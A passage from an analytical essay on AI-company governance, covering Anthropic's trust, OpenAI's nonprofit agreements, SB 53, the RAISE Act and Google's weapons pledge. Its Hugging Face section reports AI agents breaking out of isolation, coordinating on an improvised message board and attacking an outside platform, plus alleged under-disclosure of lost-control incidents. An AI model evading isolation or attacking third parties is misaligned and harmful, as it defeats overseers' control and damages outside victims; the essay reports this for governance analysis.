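Suppose Anthropic's management wants to drop a ban on some form of surveillance to win a government contract. The board has no vacancies, and all the trustees object.

The trustees can't forbid the change. Popular AI points out that Anthropic, in its filing, denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The board might not vote on it either. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board, even on whether to release a potentially dangerous model. The trustees would therefore begin by advising the company against the change and asking the directors to take it up.

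If the directors vote on the ban and the three elected by the founders support management, all four of the other directors must vote to keep the ban for it to survive. Those four don't have to do what the trustees want, because directors must use their own judgment about the interests that public benefit corporation law requires the board to balance.

The trustees can remove a dissenter from any of the trust's three unrestricted seats and elect someone who agrees with them. This would take time and attract bad publicity, but they don't need anyone's permission. The director in the seventh seat is much safer. According to 凤凰网, the committee has a say whenever the trust removes that director without cause, and voting with management isn't misconduct. A committee controlled by the founders would have an obvious reason to protect a director who had just sided with their management team, and if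 it did, the employees would decide.

| What the trust's four directors do | Keep the ban – drop it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| All four vote to keep the ban | 4–3 | The ban stays |
| One in an unrestricted seat sides with management | 3–4 | The trust replaces that director and can win 4–3 |
| The seventh director sides with management, and the committee or the employees accept a replacement | 3–4 | The trust can win 4–3 |
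| The seventh director sides with management, and both the committee and the employees refuse a replacement | 3–4 | The ban goes |
| The seventh seat is empty | 3–3 | No majority exists to overrule management, so the ban goes |

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that founders and employees could together override the trust, and the fourth row shows the clearest way to do it. The last row matters as much, because the trust has already left a seat empty for months. If the trust nominates someone the committee dislikes and the employees vote the nominee down, the seat stays open, and the deadlock favours whoever is already running the company.

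It is hard to guess how employees would vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and some would be horrified if the company dropped a surveillance ban. But they also tend to own stock, and they know the managers much better than the trustees. In 2023, a staff revolt at OpenAI helped bring back a chief executive the board had fired. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, so they wouldn't need to threaten to leave.

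Management could also sign the contract while the trustees were still trying to change the board. New directors would then have to honour the deal or pay to get out of it. The trustees might not know about the contract until then.

If the trust does hold four reliable votes, it is in a very strong position, because a board majority can dismiss the chief executive and the founders' 50.1 per cent doesn't let them remove the trust's directors. Management might well give way before the board dismissed anyone. Individuals would lose a seat or a job, so a larger contract wouldn't automatically outweigh the penalty as it can outweigh a fine on the company. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, was more doubtful. He stressed to Ortutay that the trustees would have to go through the effort of removing directors and might not manage to remove a majority.

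### Who could abolish the trust

Critics worried from the beginning that the trust might have no power over stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked.

The worry came from Anthropic's description of the trust. The company had included what it called "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues list two other routes, both of which require the trustees' agreement. The trustees could make changes together with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, together with the directors.

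Anthropic's defence of the failsafe is partly reasonable. Nobody had tried this structure before, and companies rarely get such things right the first time. The required supermajority also grew as the trust gained power. But a failsafe that makes the trust easier to adopt also makes it easier to repeal, and outsiders couldn't judge how Anthropic had balanced the two without knowing how large the supermajorities were.

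The analysis *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an older version of the company's charter. One relevant provision required either 85 per cent of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own, or a combination of votes that included 75 per cent of most of the preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy. The analysis questioned whether this was the failsafe that Anthropic had described, and suggested that the real one might be in the separate trust agreement. Any charter amendment that altered the trust also needed the votes of 75 per cent of the board, so once the trust had elected three of the five directors, the other two could not pass one alone. The analysis therefore concluded that the trust would be well protected against charter amendments, but warned that the trust agreement might still offer a way around that protection.

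Anthropic has since rewritten the charter, so these thresholds no longer apply. The September 2026 version, which loops examined, contained no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. It allowed the Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Loops inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement. It also had not published a voting agreement that apparently includes the trust and might require it to appoint directors in certain ways.

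The founders' share has changed who could use such a failsafe. Suppose that the trust agreement still contains an 85 per cent threshold and counts general votes. The founders would supply 50.1 points and would need another 34.9 from the Class A holders:

34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70 per cent of the Class A vote.

That is difficult but not impossible, particularly since the founders also own Class A shares. Everyone else combined has only 49.9 per cent, so nobody could reach 85 per cent, or even a majority, against the founders' wishes. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, according to Zinner, but they hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote.

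On these assumptions, there is now much less reason to fear that big investors would abolish a trust that cost them money. The trust depends instead on the founders' continued support. This probably protects a refusal policy better against pressure from investors, but it helps much less if the founders themselves decide to give in, for example because a government threatens the company.

### What the listing made public

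Shortly before Anthropic filed its share-offering documents, investors still knew little about the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and said Anthropic had not disclosed the rules governing it. The article also said the trust could block important decisions. The 2023 descriptions mention only a right to advance notice of some actions, so a veto would have to come from a later or unpublished document. The writer may have meant only that the trust can block decisions through the directors it elects.

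The filing on 26 October answered several of these questions. It confirmed that the trust elects a majority of the board and has no economic interest in the company, and stated that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. It also showed how far the trust's power depends on one seat. The trust agreement and the voting agreement, which would show who can remove the trustees' powers and what the trustees have promised in return, were still unpublished on 7 October. Loops thought that Anthropic might release them as part of the listing, and argued that a company whose stated purpose is humanity's benefit should have done so anyway.

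The trust is not publicly known to have blocked a decision or removed a director. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, which dropped the promise to pause training, went ahead with trust appointees on the board. The trustees may have talked management out of bad ideas in private, or managers may have avoided proposals they expected the trustees to dislike. The trustees may equally have agreed with everything, or objected and lost. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, and the trust has no duty to publish its advice.

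When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or normal commercial strategy. The trust would focus on long-range issues and extreme events, such as making sure that leaders test models for catastrophic risks before racing to market. A record of few visible interventions is therefore what the company predicted. But most refusals are part of ordinary business. An exception for one police force or one army unit may never look extreme enough for the trustees to risk a fight over the board, and a company can abandon a broad prohibition through a series of such exceptions.

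Much depends on who the trustees are. Frazier called choosing five trustees to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In his view, the founders' role in choosing the first trustees may have helped to preserve the mission, but it raises a question about the trustees' independence. Later trustees owe their places to those Anthropic picked. Shah, who has chaired the trust from the start, can presumably shape its membership more than anyone else.

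### Companies that foundations own

The trust is new, but Denmark has had something similar for generations. A Danish "industrial foundation", a nonprofit without owners or members, can hold a controlling stake in a business. Such foundations control some of the country's best-known companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Economists long expected foundation-controlled firms to do badly, since nobody at the top gets rich by running them well.

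*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) tested this by comparing foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies. The foundation-owned companies did no worse on risk-adjusted share returns, accounting profits or market value. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and three colleagues, 2018) also compared Danish firms, and found that those owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often, carried less debt and survived longer.

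These comparisons don't prove that foundation ownership causes stability. Founders are more likely to leave a foundation a healthy company than a failing one, and cautious founders may choose both a foundation and low debt. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a company must suffer commercially when people without a profit motive control its board. They are much weaker evidence that such people will turn down profitable business, because both studies measured financial performance and ownership, not whether companies kept promises that cost them money.

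*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), measures "managerial distance" in just over a hundred Danish companies. The measure is higher when a foundation's board is more separate from the management of the company it owns, and companies with more distance performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that separation lets the foundation's board judge the managers more objectively. Anthropic's trustees are similarly a separate body from its directors and managers, but the committee that can refuse their seventh director includes the company's president.

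Danish foundations also have a large financial stake and a public supervisor, both of which Anthropic's trust lacks. They usually own much of the company's capital, so they have dividends to spend and a direct interest in the firm's survival. This gives them more weight as owners, but also a reason to favor profitable contracts. The Danish Business Authority, a public agency, supervises them and must approve changes to their charters. No regulator has a comparable role for Anthropic's trust, which answers to its own members, the company, and certain large stockholders.

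Novo Nordisk shows how much power a foundation can have when it controls the general vote as well. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three quarters of the company's votes. In October 2025 it disagreed with the board over how quickly to replace directors, after the company had lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over the board. The foundation did not need a committee's consent or a vote of the employees, but it was using its power to improve the company's sales.

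## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's structure resembles that of Denmark's foundation-owned companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit company. As a charity, it answers to the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In October 2025, both let OpenAI restructure only after it accepted certain conditions. One forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security. This is much stricter than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance stockholders' interests against other interests, but it supports a refusal policy only if refusing a use counts as a matter of safety or security.

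### The original structure

Building large models costs more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was free to sacrifice profit for the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and it reserved the governance of such systems for the nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

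OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, promises that if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping this promise. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is ahead, and the promise doesn't apply if it decides that the rival fails any of these conditions.

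### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them. The nonprofit had no stockholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary, had no seat on the board.

Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

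The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay, and the company's value lay largely in them. A wealthy partner was ready to hire them all. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The directors explained their decision so briefly that employees who might have sympathised had little basis for supporting it.

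The episode is weaker evidence about refusals. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that held back one model for a month would also be asking far less of its staff than one that removed a popular boss, and the staff might well accept the decision.

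### What the nonprofit gave up

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the whole business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review, for which she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and OpenAI agreed in May 2025.

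The nonprofit still lost a good deal under the final terms. The comparison below is based on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | In all decisions | No | On safety and security only |
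| Nonprofit's control | Over management | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Profits above the cap | All to the nonprofit | None | None |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 per cent | About $30 billion | 26 per cent, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the nonprofit towards releasing models quickly. The nonprofit's stake also gives it a reason to favour profitable contracts, as with the Danish foundations.

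The Charter's promise to stop and assist barely survived. The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with the nonprofit requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which describes the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. In 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with present political questions than with a future AGI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that September. At that point Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and a company that expects to build AGI first would not expect to have to assist another project.

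### A rule against considering money

The nonprofit holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also lets it remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets, or create other stock that can vote for directors.

The most important condition for a refusal policy is in paragraph 8 of the California agreement. It requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware law normally has PBC directors balance three interests, but it also allows a company's charter to limit how the board uses its powers, and OpenAI's charter includes such a limit on these issues. Directors who dropped a safeguard to win a contract therefore could not defend the decision by citing the revenue.

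Directors could probably still count revenue. Training advanced models is very expensive, and a director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before a less careful company does. On that view, a contract that brings in revenue serves the mission. The mission is also so general that the phrase "benefits all of humanity" gives a court very little basis for rejecting a director's judgment. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version doesn't mention safety. Those changes don't alter the directors' duty, because the agreement ties directors to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

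The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, has firmer powers. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. That September he left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The 2025 agreement preserves the committee's authority to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can require them even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would allow the release.

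Kolter cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's other members may sit on both the nonprofit's board and the PBC's. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must show that contract to California's attorney general but does not have to make it public.

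### Whether a refusal is a safety decision

The California agreement doesn't define "safety and security". It refers to a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, also unpublished, under which the committee oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". This wording fits some kinds of refusal much better than others.

| Decision | Does the committee's authority cover it? |
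|---|---|
| Releasing a model with weaker safeguards against helping to make biological weapons | Almost certainly |
| Building a version for one customer that refuses less | Probably, since someone has to release it |
| Supplying an existing model to an army | Arguable |
| Deleting a ban on surveillance from the usage policy | Arguable |
| Lobbying against an AI safety law | Probably not |

The argument for including a military contract is that installing a model on an army's network is a deployment in which errors can kill people. The agreement refers to "AI systems" as well as models, so an existing model in a new military product might count as a separate release.

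A second, narrower reading is possible because the committee's approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If the committee reviewed only major releases before October 2025, the company could argue that the right covers only those releases. AI developers also often use "safety" to mean preventing a model from malfunctioning or helping a criminal, and treat a government's lawful use of a working model as a policy question. The second reading seems likelier in practice, because it suits the company, and the company decides what to bring to the committee.

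The committee could resist that. Paragraph 8 applies to "all actions and decisions" of its members in that role, so if they reviewed a surveillance contract, they would have to disregard the money at stake. The PBC might dispute their right to block the contract, but it would have to make that case to the nonprofit that appoints its directors.

In a review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to explain how it interprets the phrase and to disclose whether the committee had any say in its February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. That contract would have been a natural occasion to settle the question. Nobody has said publicly that the committee reviewed it.

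### What each attorney general can enforce

Two attorneys general have the job of defending OpenAI's mission, while Anthropic's structure gives no public official that job. Under Delaware law, Attorney General Jennings represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and her office notes that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". She therefore has standing to act for someone whom police track with OpenAI's models, at least if the nonprofit's directors neglected their duty, but that person can't make her do so.

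Jennings set out her conditions in a statement that she would not object to the restructuring. Bonta also has a signed contract with nearly the same conditions. He can take disputes under it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the contract ends only if both sides consent in writing. His office can meet the PBC's senior managers every quarter.

The nonprofit must notify Bonta 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or a loss of its Class N rights, and must pay for the experts he hires to examine the plan. He can't veto the plan, but three weeks is enough time to go to court. He must also be told in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. The agreement doesn't require advance notice of changes to the usage policy, so an attorney general might learn from the news that OpenAI had dropped a prohibition.

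The contract also doesn't specify a penalty. A court could order OpenAI to do what it promised, but an order to appoint a director or publish a report would be a small burden on the company. In the inequality between pressures and devices, the agreement raises p, the chance that somebody enforces the commitment, much more than it raises L, the company's loss from a breach.

OpenAI's conditions are more secure than the single bet in Schelling's example because the company would have to win over two officials in different states to escape them. But both officials are elected politicians with other priorities. The California agreement opens with several clauses on the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to the state. California's announcement of the terms, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), lists the company's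 promise to stay in California alongside the protection of safety and charitable assets. An official who has bargained to keep an employer in the state may be slow to punish it for breaking its conditions.

Private people have much less power to enforce the contract, since its only parties are Bonta's office and the nonprofit. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in *Musk v. Altman*, claiming that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he gave money for. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case went on. At the trial in spring 2026, however, OpenAI's directors had to describe under oath how they supervise the company.

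### The committee at work

Kolter testified at the trial that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed releases. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is better evidence than anything available about Anthropic's trust. It also counts against the argument in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, end up resolving every tension in favour of financial interest, because delaying a model while rivals release theirs costs money. But nobody has published which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. The committee gained its powers in 2024, so both delays may have come before the agreements. A delay is also easier for the company to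 accept than a permanent refusal, because it can still sell the product.

The committee's members are part-time directors, who depend on others to tell them what is happening inside a company of thousands. The agreement requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public sign that, as of September 2026, the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the PBC, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can halt the PBC's releases, though he was answering a question about safety research and may have been speaking loosely.

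The two boards also have nearly the same members. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. OpenAI named Paul Christiano on 9 September. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

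Christiano was a surprisingly independent choice for the OpenAI board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

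However, Kolter and Christiano are only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors, and the other nine also sit on the PBC's board. Removing a PBC director takes six votes if all eleven take part, so the two would need to persuade four of those nine. Many of these colleagues also have business interests of their own. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year, notes that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares in Cerebras. Under the agreement, the PBC's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

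OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first year ended on 28 October 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early December. The report would be the obvious place to explain what the committee delayed and why.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the preceding weeks, mostly from OpenAI's own reports. From 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it was not required. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging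 Face over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Continuing the test in June and resuming it in July were safety and security decisions by any reading. But the rule about considering only the mission binds directors, and employees seem to have made these decisions. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

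The committee's strongest power applies when OpenAI wants to release a model, because OpenAI must then ask for its approval. These models were still in testing. The committee's remit includes development, but continuing an evaluation doesn't trigger a request for approval. Refusal policies can fail in the same way if a sales team quietly grants a customer an exception on a model already on the market, because there is no release to submit for approval.

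In August, OpenAI paused a significant number of training and testing workloads for its next models, called Astra, until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. The pause must have been expensive, and it is some evidence that OpenAI can put safety ahead of speed, at least after a public disaster. The company has not said whether the committee asked for the pause.

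### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the PBC and the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

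The claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to companies without any nonprofit parent. Bonta could have brought much the same case if the restructuring agreement had never existed. One likely attraction of these laws is that they come with remedies, whereas the agreement names none. The state is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the attack as a violation by both defendants, the penalty would be

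17,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $85 million.

That is about 0.01 per cent of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. Counting every user OpenAI misled would give a far larger figure. Even so, a court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

In the suit, Bonta also argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive because the company didn't live up to them. A developer that advertised a refusal policy and secretly made exceptions might face a similar claim, while one that openly withdrew the policy would be much less likely to face one.

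### A planned stock market listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public offering in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Days later, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating its treatment of users, data and children (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

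A listing wouldn't by itself end the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock and not from the size of its stake. It could weaken the nonprofit's hold on individual directors. Other stockholders can remove a PBC director with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit holds 26 per cent, its opponents need

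66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90 per cent of all the other shares.

If new share sales reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15 per cent, removing a director would take about 78 per cent of the other shareholders' votes. That is still a very high bar, and the nonprofit would choose the replacement. But the lower threshold might matter to a director who had angered investors by defending an expensive refusal.

The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N stock, and nine of its eleven members sit on the for-profit company's board, which would gain from being free of it. New investors might well ask for this, or for a smaller concession. Bonta would then get 21 days' notice and a chance to object before the nonprofit agreed, but his agreement with OpenAI doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

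## Public pledges and published safety frameworks

Few people can enforce an AI company's published pledge about what it won't do with its models. The pledge is usually not a contract with its readers, and the company can change it later. The company faces legal risk mainly when its conduct contradicts its public statements.

### When the law holds a company to its word

The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Under this rule, as with Bonta's deception claim against OpenAI, a developer risks more by secretly making exceptions to a refusal policy than by openly withdrawing it.

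A company can't always apply a rewritten promise retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, but did so anyway and then changed its privacy policy to allow the practice. In a 2004 settlement, the FTC barred the company from applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one, and made it hand over the $4,608 it had earned. Unlike Gateway's customers, who gave the company their information in reliance on its promise, the people an AI system targets have usually given the developer nothing.

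Private plaintiffs can't sue under section 5, but they can under some state laws, and California's once let almost anyone sue. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the law can punish if it is false, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. In 2004 California's voters narrowed the law to require that private plaintiffs have lost money or property. Someone whom the police track with an AI model would rarely meet that test. The state's attorney general doesn't have to meet it, and Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the same unfair competition law.

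Investors can sue under securities law if a materially false statement costs them money. Courts often dismiss general statements of principle as too vague to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned after breaking the ethics code he had promoted, but in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the company because it regarded the code as aspirational. Investors would have a much better case over a specific false statement, such as that a company has no contracts for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's listing also made it subject to a stricter rule, under which people who bought the new shares can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They must still have lost money, however, and a developer's share price may well rise when it drops a refusal policy to win a large contract.

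### What SB 53 penalises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers follow their own safety frameworks. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it then applies. It faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does any of the following:

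1. It fails to publish or send in a document that the act requires, or the document doesn't comply with the act.
2. It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.
3. It fails to report a critical safety incident.
4. It fails to comply with its own framework.

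Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework rules therefore don't cover a developer's ban on using its model to track dissidents. SB 53 restrains the federal government least, though it is the customer with the most power over a developer. The framework rules exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

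One clause does cover ordinary refusal policies. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's uses. Outsiders can compare these lists across releases. But the developer could probably leave out an exception for a single agency, because it isn't generally applicable.

Under SB 53, a company may weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework and no standard for the justification. A company could replace "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing", explain that competition has increased, and stay within the law. It would still be liable for any violations of the old version committed while it applied.

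This is the lawful exit that reduces the expected penalty, pL, to zero. Even without it, the penalty is small, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. In the earlier example, it took a penalty of about $2.3 billion, or 2,300 violations at $1 million each, for the company to withstand the customer's threat. SB 53 probably does more to raise p, the chance of enforcement, because it protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general.

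New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The comparison below draws on the bill (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and a summary by the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer approaches ten subjects | Describe in detail how it handles them |
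| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Time to report most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can sue over a broken framework | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Weakening the framework | Allowed, with a justification within 30 days | The same |

Legislators in both states considered much larger penalties. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under New York's original penalties, a few repeated violations could have cost a developer more than $100 million, at least comparable to the profit from a large contract.

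### Google's promise on weapons and surveillance

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and within a week it published a set of AI principles.

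The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. These included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

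Google may have lost a good deal of business because of the promise. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have used the principles as a convenient reason to leave a contest it expected to lose.

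On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. International law lets armies use most weapons, so Google could build weapons and still follow the new principles. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

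Five months later the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and in December 2025 it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI platform for its staff. Google may not have needed to change its promise to win the contract, because Anthropic won one of the same size while its usage policy still restricted weapons and surveillance. No regulator seems to have challenged Google, and it is hard to see on what grounds one could have, since Google publicly replaced the promise before acting against it.

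### OpenAI's ban on military use

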